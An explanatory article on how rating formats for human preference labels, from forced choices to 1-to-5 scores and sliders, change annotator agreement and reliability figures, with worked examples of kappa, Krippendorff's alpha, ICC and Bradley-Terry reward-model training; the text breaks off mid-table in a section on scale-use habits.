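# How Rating Scale Formats Affect the Reliability of Human Preference Labels

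## How human preference labels are collected and used

Human preference labels are people's judgments of AI model outputs. A label may record which of two answers is better, how good a single answer is, or whether an answer has a particular property. AI developers collect these labels to train language models, and researchers use them to compare models. The people who make the judgments are called annotators. An item is what an annotator judges, either one response or a pair of responses to the same prompt.

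Annotators usually record their opinions in a fixed rating format, such as a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a score from 1 to 5. The format limits what anyone can learn from the labels and affects how often annotators appear to agree.

### One judgment in five formats

Consider a request for a five-day itinerary in Portugal that focuses on surfing, an example that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave to their annotators. Suppose that model A returns a five-day plan with surfing on four of the days, and model B returns a five-day plan with surfing on two. An annotator finds both plans usable and thinks that A fits the request better. Here is that one opinion in five formats:

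| Format | What the annotator enters | Direction | Strength | Ties | Absolute quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary criterion: "Does the plan cover five days?" | A: yes; B: yes | Only if the answers differ | No | Only on this property | Only on this property |
| Forced choice | A | Yes | No | No | No |
| Graded preference, seven options | A is better | Yes | Three levels | Only with a middle option | Almost none |
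| Separate ratings, 1 to 5 | A: 4; B: 3 | If the scores differ | Coarse | Yes | Yes |
| Separate sliders, 0 to 100 | A: 78; B: 64 | Nearly always | Fine | Rare | Yes |

The binary criterion does not capture the preference because both plans cover five days. The question "Is there surfing on most days?" would have distinguished them. How well a set of yes-or-no questions captures a preference depends on which questions are asked.

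A forced choice between two responses produces a winner even when neither is valid. An example in the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two responses are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. For such cases, Wang and colleagues added a seventh option, "neither response is valid", to six graded ones that run from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. They left out a tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences.

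Real ties still occur, and the guidelines require annotators to prefer the shorter response when two seem equal. An annotator who follows this rule will enter "slightly better", so the label doesn't distinguish a tie from a small but real preference. Other projects let annotators declare a tie. *TaP* (2025) offers a win for either response or a tie, and the five-option scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has "about the same" in the middle. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech systems for Indian languages, splits the tie into "both good" and "both bad", which recovers a little of the information about absolute quality that side-by-side choices usually leave out.

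Separate ratings record absolute quality, but with only five levels, two responses can both earn a 3 even when one is preferable. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators rated and compared the same pairs, and they consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Some of that consistency may come from the rule to choose the shorter answer in a tie, since annotators who see a tie and follow the rule will all pick the same response.

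Ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale, so the same score can mean different things from different people. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 for the strictest expert to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts.

### Judging alone or together, and the number of answers

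The designer of a format decides whether annotators judge one response alone or compare two, and how many answers they can choose from. Annotators judge a single response with a binary criterion (two possible answers), a 1-to-5 rating (five) or a slider (101, in whole numbers). They compare two responses with a forced choice (two) or a graded preference (seven).

Studies often change both how responses are judged (side by side or separately) and how many answer options there are, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the results. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested language models standing in for human annotators. They recorded which of two responses a model favoured, rewrote the losing response to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the model compared the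 responses side by side and in about 9% when it scored them separately. They attribute the gap to the act of comparison and may well be right, but the number of options also differed, with three (A, B or tie) in the side-by-side format and seven in the separate one.

The number of possible answers is easier to isolate. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people score items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and kept the interface and the rest of the procedure the same. However, annotators could enter fractions, so the 0-to-5 scale offered many more than six answers.

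Separate ratings can also include an element of comparison. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators give each response its own score but rate the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better response would get a much higher score. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) linked ratings and preferences by rule. Annotators may enter "slightly better" if the two responses' helpfulness ratings differ by at most one point, while "much better" requires a gap of at least two. All three HelpSteer datasets come from researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia. Part of the agreement between ratings and preferences in such data comes from the instructions.

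### Where the labels go

Developers mainly use preference labels to train reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The format of the labels decides how the reward model can learn from them. With side-by-side choices, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that one response wins. If the reward model gives the chosen response the score r₁ and the rejected response r₂, its training penalty is

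penalty = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With equal scores, σ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. With the chosen response two points ahead, σ is 0.88 and the penalty falls to 0.13, so training pushes the scores apart in the direction of the annotators' choice. A forced choice supplies all the information that this formula needs. A graded preference supplies more, and Wang and colleagues used it in HelpSteer2-Preference by multiplying the penalty by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. Separate ratings allow a simpler method: the reward model predicts the rating itself, and the penalty is the squared error.

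A reward model cannot learn information that the label format leaves out. The Bradley-Terry penalty depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding ten points to every score for that prompt would not change it. Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer2 paper that the resulting scores can therefore be used to compare responses to the same prompt, but not responses to different prompts. A reward model trained on ratings does not have this limit.

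Researchers also use preference labels to rank finished models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* similarly compares speech systems, using a Bradley-Terry model to convert annotators' choices into one score per system. The researchers recalculated the scores on 500 random resamples of the choices to estimate confidence intervals, and counted one system as strictly better than another only if its whole interval lay above the other's.

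Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many helpfulness benchmarks use a model judge instead. Wang and colleagues used three of these benchmarks to test models they had trained with HelpSteer2. In MT-Bench, the judge scores answers to 160 prompts from 1 to 10, and the benchmark reports the average. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard instead compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, on 805 and 500 prompts respectively. Model judges, like human annotators, can therefore either score answers individually or compare them.

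Researchers then have to check the model judge against human labels, so the check can be no better than those labels. Wang and colleagues compared ten models' MT-Bench scores with their human-based Chatbot Arena ratings. Scores from a newer version of GPT-4 accounted for 82% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 70% for the default judge. They also found that the default judge had written wrong reference answers to 13 of the 30 questions on coding, mathematics and reasoning. For *TaP*, researchers had people label 300 individual response pairs and counted how often model judges gave the same label.

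### What guidelines mean by helpfulness

Many of these projects ask annotators to judge helpfulness, which is a broad term. In the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, Wang and colleagues define it as "an 'Overall Quality' rating that accounts for all other axes above". Those axes are correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, and length. Annotators are also told to consider any other relevant quality. They must combine all of this into one rating from 1 to 5 without a formula.

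An example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines shows how a helpfulness rating can combine several judgments. The prompt contains a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it includes religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets a 3. Both get full marks for correctness and coherence, so the lost point can only reflect the longer wording. An annotator who understood both responses perfectly but cared less about brevity could reasonably give both a 4.

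The qualities that a helpfulness score reflects can also change between datasets, even when the label's name stays the same. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness scores, up from 0.85 in the first HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because newer models almost always write coherently, so good and bad responses now differ mostly in factual accuracy.

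Other teams have defined helpfulness differently. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. They treated truthfulness and harmlessness as separate criteria. Annotators put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the preferred response could depend on which instructions they were following. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let annotators rely on their own intuitions about helpfulness, but told them that lying isn't helpful. Even a detailed definition can combine several qualities in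 one rating. To reach the top level of the helpfulness scale in *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a response must answer directly, follow the important instructions, be complete, handle nuance and stay relevant.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how often different annotators give the same answer to the same item, or how close their answers are. If two annotators compare the same ten pairs and pick the same winner in eight, they agree on 80% of the items. Some of those matches would occur by chance, and several statistics are meant to correct for that.

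Reliability is the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between items, as opposed to chance or the habits of annotators. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, describes measures for numerical scores in these terms. Suppose that two annotators rate three very different responses, one giving 1, 3 and 5 and the other 2, 3 and 4. They then rate three similar responses, one giving 3, 4 and 4 and the other 4, 4 and 3. In both cases they match once and differ by one point twice, so their agreement is identical. But reliability is high for the first set, because the scores clearly separate a poor response from a good one and most of their variation comes from the responses. Reliability is essentially zero for the second set, because the responses barely differ and the annotators' small disagreements outweigh those differences.

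A label is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. In the earlier question about Singapore, three annotators might each find the answer "10 pm" clear and direct and mark it as correct without looking up the time difference. They would agree perfectly but all be wrong, and adding more annotators of the same kind would not help. A shared bias toward confident prose would similarly raise agreement while lowering validity.

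### Pilot studies and calibration

A pilot study is a small trial of the questions, scale and instructions before the main collection, and it can reveal very basic problems. In *Dialog Policy Learning for Joint Clarification and Active Learning Queries* (2020), researchers planned a chat-like interface, but very few workers in the pilot could complete even a simple qualification task in it. Many more workers qualified after the researchers switched to one question per page.

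Calibration is training and discussion meant to make annotators use a scale in the same way. *KnowVis* (2026), a study of image generators, gave annotators shared training on the scoring rules, typical examples and borderline cases, then required them to pass a test against reference scores before starting. Such a test shows that annotators can reproduce the reference scores, so any mistake in those scores will spread to everyone who passes. Calibration can also continue during labelling. While annotators were working on HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues clarified how to handle awkward cases, such as scoring helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear.

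## How agreement is calculated and why the format changes the figure

Researchers can choose from many agreement coefficients, and the same labels can look poor under one and excellent under another. *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* compared 20 of them on four data sets and found very different values for the same data. The rating format also changes the figure, so two annotators with the same opinions will get a different result on a slider than when they choose between A and B.

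### Five coefficients for the same ten ratings

Suppose that two annotators rate ten responses for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Second annotator | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

They give the same score to four responses and differ by one point on the other six. These are the common coefficients for those ratings:

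| Coefficient | Formula | Result | Formats it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | matches ÷ items | 40% | Binary criteria, forced choices |
| Cohen's kappa | (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ) | 0.24 | Binary criteria, forced choices; two annotators |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 1 − observed ÷ expected squared gap | 0.83 | Ratings, graded preferences; two annotators |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered labels | 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ, where every mismatch counts as 1 | 0.27 | Binary criteria, forced choices; any number of annotators |
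| Krippendorff's alpha, equally spaced scores | 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ, where a mismatch counts as its squared gap | 0.83 | Ratings, graded preferences, sliders; any number of annotators |
| ICC, one annotator | variance between items ÷ total variance | 0.84 | Ratings, sliders; any number of annotators |

Percentage agreement includes agreement that happens by chance. Two people who tossed coins to choose between A and B would agree on about half of the pairs.

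Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. The observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.40. Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each annotator assigned the same mix of scores at random. Across the 10 items, the first annotator used the five levels 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 times respectively, and the second used them 2, 2, 2, 3 and 1 times. Multiplying the two annotators' shares at each level and adding the products gives Pₑ = 0.21, so kappa is (0.40 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

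Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 3 as a complete disagreement, the same as a 5 against a 1. That makes sense for labels without an order, but it overstates disagreement between ratings. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the squared gap between the two scores. In the example, the average squared gap is 0.6. Pairing every score from the first annotator with every score from the second gives an average of 3.46. The coefficient is therefore 1 − 0.6 ÷ 3.46 = 0.83.

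Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic, comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it works for any number of annotators and allows missing labels. The researcher has to decide how to measure the distance between two labels. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four annotators, twelve items and seven missing labels. Alpha was 0.743 when the numbers were treated as names, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as equally spaced scores.

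With two annotators, unordered labels and no missing labels, alpha and Cohen's kappa are very close. *Counting on Consensus* calls them mathematically equivalent, which is slightly wrong. In a ten-item example from Krippendorff's paper, alpha is 0.095 and kappa is 0.091. They differ because alpha pools the two annotators' answers before calculating chance agreement and adjusts for the small sample.

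The ICC splits the variation in scores by source. In the ten ratings, differences between responses contribute a variance of 1.59, the second annotator's greater strictness contributes 0.06, and everything else contributes 0.24. The ICC for absolute agreement is 1.59 ÷ (1.59 + 0.06 + 0.24) = 0.84. The ICC for consistency leaves out the strictness and is 0.87. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) recommends reporting both when they differ, because a gap indicates a systematic difference between annotators.

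The choice of version can matter a lot. If the second annotator had scored every response exactly one point below the first, the consistency ICC would be 1 even though the two never gave the same score. Ignoring that difference is harmless if both annotators rate every response and we only want a ranking. If different annotators rate different responses, a strict annotator will lower the scores of the responses they rate, so absolute agreement is the relevant figure. Papers sometimes confuse the two. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) describes its ICC as a measure of "absolute consistency", but the formula it prints is for the consistency ICC, which ignores differences in strictness.

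Results as far apart as 0.24 and 0.83 can both be correct because the two annotators seldom pick the same number but put the responses in nearly the same order.

### Cutting a judgment into A or B

It's possible to work out what the loss of strength in a forced choice does to the agreement figure.

Suppose that for each pair, an annotator forms a private judgment of how much better A is than B. A positive value means A and a negative value means B. Across many pairs, each annotator's judgments follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the two annotators' judgments have a correlation of r. Call the first annotator's judgment x. The second annotator's judgment is then

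y = r·x + √(1 − r²)·z

where z is a random quantity with the same distribution as x but independent of it. We can plot each pair of responses as a point with coordinates x and z. Points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre.

The first annotator switches from A to B at the line x = 0, and the second switches at the line y = 0. Both lines pass through the centre, and the angle between them is arccos(r). The annotators disagree only about points in the two opposite wedges between the lines. Those wedges take up a share arccos(r)/π of the full circle, which gives

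agreement = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Chance agreement is 1/2 because each annotator picks A half of the time. Putting both into the formula for kappa gives

kappa = 2·arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation of the uncut judgments | Agreement on A or B | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

With r = 0.5, the angle between the lines is 60 degrees, so the annotators disagree on a third of the pairs. Kappa is only 0.33, although the same two people's scores would correlate at 0.5 if they could record their judgments on a fine scale. Even with a correlation of 0.9, they disagree on about one pair in seven, because many pairs are so close that a slight difference of opinion changes the answer.

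The formula can also be inverted to give the correlation from an agreement rate: r = sin(π × (agreement − 1/2)). *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) quotes published agreement rates of 63% for judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and 73% to 77% for text summaries. An agreement of 63% implies a correlation of about 0.40, and 75%, the midpoint of the range for summaries, implies about 0.71. This gap of 12 percentage points in agreement therefore corresponds to a large difference in how alike the annotators' judgments are.

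These conversions assume that the judgments follow a normal distribution, that both annotators switch from one response to the other at the midpoint, and that nobody can answer that the responses are equal. Real collections of pairs can badly violate the first assumption. If annotators all agree on half of the pairs and choose at random on the other half, agreement is again 75%, but a correlation of 0.71 doesn't describe either half. The calculation also assumes that annotators would form the same judgments in either format, which only an experiment can test. I would therefore treat the implied r as a rough conversion between formats.

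### Weights and merged categories

The same calculation shows why researchers can't directly compare a weighted kappa from a graded scale with an unweighted kappa from a binary one. If the two annotators with r = 0.5 rate on a five-level scale and use every level equally often, their quadratic-weighted kappa will be about 0.45, compared with 0.33 for the forced choice. They agree exactly as much as before, but a researcher who ran both formats might conclude that people agree better when they can express degrees of preference.

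More levels tend to raise the figure further. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) showed in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories* that quadratic-weighted kappa can be expected to rise with the number of categories under a broad range of conditions. Linear-weighted kappa appeared less sensitive to the number of categories. Linear weights count a two-point gap as twice as bad as a one-point gap, while quadratic weights count it as four times as bad. For the ten ratings above, linear-weighted kappa is 0.59, compared with 0.83 for quadratic-weighted kappa.

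A five-point scale can be cut into "low" and "high" in four places. For the ten ratings, the kappas at those cuts are 0.62, 0.78, 0.40 and 0.62, from the lowest cut to the highest. Warrens (2011) proved in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas* that the linearly weighted kappa for the full scale is a weighted average of these binary kappas, which here is 0.59. A researcher who converts the ratings to yes or no could therefore report a kappa as low as 0.40 or as high as 0.78, depending on where they cut the scale.

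Merging categories can also move kappa in either direction when the labels are unordered. Warrens (2010) proved in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* that practically any table with three or more categories has one pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. His example comes from a study of 200 couples, in which the mother and the father each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Kappa was 0.49 with all three descriptions. It fell to 0.31 when he merged the first and second, and rose to 0.56 when he instead merged the second and third.

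The two mergers have different effects because they remove different disagreements. Parents confused types 2 and 3 on 8% of the children, close to the 9% expected by chance, so they could barely tell these types apart. Merging them removes a distinction that the parents weren't making. Parents confused types 1 and 2 on 12% of the children, far below the 33% expected by chance, so merging these types discards the evidence that parents could tell them apart well.

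With more categories, merging can produce a wider range of kappas. Warrens also merged categories in a five-category table of the occupational status of British fathers and sons. The original kappa was 0.18, and one series of mergers raised it to 0.41 while another lowered it to −0.28. The second series combined categories that weren't next to each other, which nobody would do with a rating scale. But researchers do merge "slightly better" with "much better", or drop ties, and those decisions change the coefficient too.

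Merging levels of a rating scale may affect percentage agreement and kappa very differently. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two language models label how other models answered questions about disputed inventions. On a three-level scale, the two labelling models agreed on 79.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.61. When the researchers merged two of the levels, agreement rose to 97.0% but kappa barely changed, at 0.60. Only about one answer in twenty fell outside the merged level, so most of the additional agreement would be expected by chance.

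### When nearly every answer is the same

Such lopsided answers are common with binary criteria, because most responses from a good model pass an easy test. They can lower kappa to zero even when annotators almost never disagree.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preferences in the right situations. Each test item pairs a situation where the preference should guide the answer with one where it shouldn't. Two annotators checked 200 pairs and judged, among other things, whether the two situations made a properly controlled comparison. On that question, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was exactly 0.

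The first annotator always said yes and the second said yes 99.5% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 99.5%, the same as the observed agreement. Kappa is therefore 0, its value for chance agreement. If the first annotator had rejected the same pair as the second, a change of one answer out of 400, kappa would have been 1, its value for perfect agreement. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a large collection of web text, includes a short proof that as observed and expected agreement both approach 1, tiny changes in either can produce large swings in kappa.

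Other questions in the same check produced equally odd results:

| Question in the PairPref check | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply in this situation? | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the pair properly controlled? | 99.50% | 0 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 100% | Undefined |

The first question has a high kappa because the pairs were designed so that the preference would apply in about half of the situations. On the last question, both annotators said yes every time, so the kappa formula becomes zero divided by zero.

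Skew changes both percentage agreement and kappa even when the annotators' underlying judgments stay the same. With r = 0.5 and a cut at the midpoint, agreement was 67% and kappa was 0.33. If we move the cut so that only 10% of items pass, agreement rises to 86% and kappa falls to 0.25. The second set of labels therefore looks much better by percentage agreement but worse by kappa.

Some coefficients avoid the collapse by defining chance differently. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that chance-corrected coefficients differ mainly in this definition. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha estimate chance from the answers annotators gave. Bennett's S assumes that a guessing annotator would pick every option equally often, and it gives 0.99 for the 200 pairs in PairPref. Gwet's AC1, another coefficient for skewed labels, also comes out above 0.99.

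I don't think 0.99 is a better figure than 0. The annotators clearly agree that most of the pairs are fine, but there is no evidence that they would agree on a bad one, because only one pair was rejected, and only by one of them. Reporting the rare answers directly is more useful. Lu and colleagues did this for the question about natural requests, where one annotator rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap.

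### Answers coded by screen position

A coding mistake can also eliminate measured agreement. Researchers often randomise which response appears first, because annotators may favour one position. If the data file records only the letter, two annotators who prefer the same response will appear to disagree when one saw it as A and the other as B.

Let p be the probability that the annotators really prefer the same response. Half of the time they see the responses in the same order, and their letters match with probability p. The other half of the time they see them in opposite orders, and their letters match only when they disagree, with probability 1 − p. Recorded agreement is therefore

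½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

for every value of p. Alpha will be close to zero whether the annotators agree perfectly or choose at random.

This seems to have happened to one of the figures in Broukhim and colleagues' study. Alpha for the raw choices between text responses was 0.03, which they attribute to the balanced order of presentation. The same annotators' slider scores had an ICC of 0.24, which is low but clearly above zero. Recoding every answer by the identity of the response before calculating anything fixes the problem, and keeping the screen position in a separate column makes it possible to check for position effects.

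### Averaging several annotators

An ICC of 0.24 describes the scores of one annotator. Many datasets publish an average instead, and averages are more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out. If a share r of the variance in one annotator's scores comes from the items, the remaining 1 − r is noise. Averaging k annotators leaves the first part alone and divides the noise by k. The reliability of the average is then

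R = r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For a single-annotator ICC of 0.24, it gives:

| Annotators per item | Calculation | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.72 ÷ 1.48 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.96 ÷ 1.72 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 2.16 ÷ 2.92 | 0.74 |

Broukhim and colleagues had about nine annotators per text response and reported an ICC of 0.738 for the average of their ratings. Raising the ICC to 0.8 would take 13 annotators per item, and raising it to 0.9 would take 29.

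When a paper reports "an ICC of 0.74", the figure could describe individual annotators who are fairly reliable or the average of nine annotators who are each very noisy. Someone who plans to collect one label per item needs to know which.

The formula assumes that the annotators are interchangeable and make independent errors, so it counts any bias they share as part of the signal.

*Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa for binary labels is a kind of intraclass correlation. The drop from 0.5 on a fine scale to 0.33 on a forced choice is therefore a real loss of reliability in the recorded labels, even though the annotators' opinions haven't changed. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of two forced choices has a reliability of 0.5, the same as one judgment on a fine scale. If a forced choice takes less than half as long as a fine-scale judgment, it could be the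 better use of annotators' time.

### Turning choices into scores

Side-by-side choices don't give each response a score, so researchers need a model to produce one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927. Every response has a true quality, but an annotator perceives that quality with some random error, and picks whichever response seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then

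probability that A wins = Φ(d)

where d is the gap in quality divided by the typical size of the error in the comparison, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below d. The midpoint calculation earlier in this section is a version of Thurstone's model in which the gaps themselves follow a normal distribution across pairs.

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve that appears in the training penalty for reward models:

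probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where s_A and s_B are the scores of the two responses. In practice, the two models give similar results. Suppose that A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 75%. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A beats C in 90% of comparisons, and Thurstone's model predicts 91%. Neither model in its basic form can represent a cycle in which most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. That could happen if they pay attention to accuracy in one comparison and to style in another.

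These models also explain why agreement depends so much on which pairs a researcher selects. If each annotator independently prefers A with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When 75% of people prefer A, expected agreement is 62.5%, close to the 63% that Broukhim and colleagues quote for helpfulness and harmlessness, so even careful annotators could produce that figure. When 95% prefer A, expected agreement rises to 90.5%. A dataset that pairs strong responses with weak ones will therefore show higher agreement than one that pairs similar responses, even with the same annotators and format.

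### What to report with the figure

To interpret an agreement figure, a reader needs to know the coefficient and its weights, the answer options, how often annotators used each option, and how the researchers treated ties and merged categories. The reader also needs to know how many annotators rated each item, whether the figure describes one annotator or an average, and whether the researchers removed any items or annotators before calculating it. For an ICC, researchers should also report the statistical model, whether they measured absolute agreement or consistency, and a confidence interval, according to guidelines by Terry Koo and Mae Li summarised in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*.

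A study can report these details in a few lines, as in this invented example. Three annotators from a pool of 40 compared each of 1,000 pairs on a six-option graded scale without ties, and 55% of the answers were "slightly better" for one side or the other. The answers were recoded by response, and no pairs were removed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45 for equally spaced scores, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.49, and 0.31 for the direction of the preference alone. The figure for direction alone is the one to compare with a forced-choice study. To calculate the interval, researchers should resample whole items, since labels for the same item aren't independent. Lu and colleagues did this in PairPref by resampling complete pairs 5,000 times.

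Many papers describe their agreement figure with a label such as "moderate" or "substantial". The best-known labels for kappa come from Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020) points out that such guidelines lack theoretical support. Authors also apply them inconsistently. For example, *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* calls both an alpha of 0.81 and an ICC of 0.84 "almost perfect", although its own thresholds for those coefficients use the words "high" and "excellent".

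The labels for ICC values also vary between papers. The stroke review cites Koo and Li for a scale on which 0.74 is "moderate". *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which describes a collection of emotional speech recordings, cites the same guidelines for a scale on which 0.74 is "good".

Even if everyone used the same cut-offs, the label would depend on which coefficient they chose. The two annotators who rated ten responses at the start of this section have "fair" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale by plain kappa, but "almost perfect" agreement by quadratic-weighted kappa.

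## What survey research and machine translation found about rating scales

Psychologists and market researchers compared rating scales for decades before anyone used them to train language models. Machine translation researchers have used human annotators to judge systems every year since 2006 and have changed the official format several times.

### How many points a scale needs

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them undergraduates at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Each person first gave an overall score from 0 to 100, then rated five aspects of the service, such as promptness and individual attention, on 11 different scales. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 numbered points. For the last, respondents wrote a number from 0 to 100. Only the ends had labels,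 "very poor" and "very good", and each respondent saw the scales in a different random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the same questionnaire again.

The last three columns below show how respondents rated the scales themselves, out of 100:

| Points | Test-retest reliability | Correlation with overall score | Easy to use | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
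| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81 | 87 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 82 | 86 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 81 | 85 | 63 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 82 | 83 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 81 | 82 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 77 | 78 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

Preston and Colman found that respondents repeated their ratings most closely on scales with about 7 to 10 points. The two-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with 6 to 10 points, and the 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with 8 or 9. The correlations with the overall score, which they used as their main test of validity, didn't differ significantly between scales. They recommended 7, 9 or 10 points.

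These results probably understate the drawbacks of a very short scale. To test validity, Preston and Colman added up each person's five answers, so even the two-point scale gave six possible totals. A single yes-or-no rating of a model response has only two possible values.

Their reliability also differs somewhat from the kind that matters for preference labels. Respondents rated places of their own choosing, and a person who was lenient both times, two weeks apart, made the scale look more reliable. When several annotators judge the same response, differences in leniency make them disagree.

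A short calculation shows why extra points soon stop helping. Suppose that an annotator's private judgments follow a normal distribution and that they use every level of the scale equally often. The squared correlation between the private judgment and the recorded score is then the share of variation that the scale keeps:

| Levels | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation kept | 64% | 79% | 86% | 89% | 92% | 94% |

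Going from two levels to five recovers most of the loss, while going from seven to ten adds only two percentage points.

Lozano and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, found the same pattern in simulated data. They generated answers to 30 questions for samples of 50 to 500 people and varied the number of options from two to nine. Reliability and validity both improved with more options, but hardly at all beyond seven. Lozano and colleagues put the best number between four and seven.

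The two studies differ on both ends of that range. A four-point scale was acceptable in the simulation but among the worst in Preston and Colman's experiment. Preston and Colman also preferred scales of up to ten points. Simulated respondents don't get confused or bored, so the simulation couldn't show whether people struggle with long scales. The drop at 101 points in the experiment is only weak evidence that they do, because respondents had to write a number instead of circling one.

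Older studies disagree even more. Preston and Colman cite a 1971 experiment by Michael Matell and Jacob Jacoby, who compared scales of 2 to 19 points and concluded that the number of points did not affect reliability or validity.

### Habits that separate ratings invite

People also use the same scale differently. Some avoid the ends, and others use little else. Suppose that three annotators privately rank five responses in exactly the same order, but score them like this:

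| | Worst | Second worst | Middle | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the whole scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Avoids the ends | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
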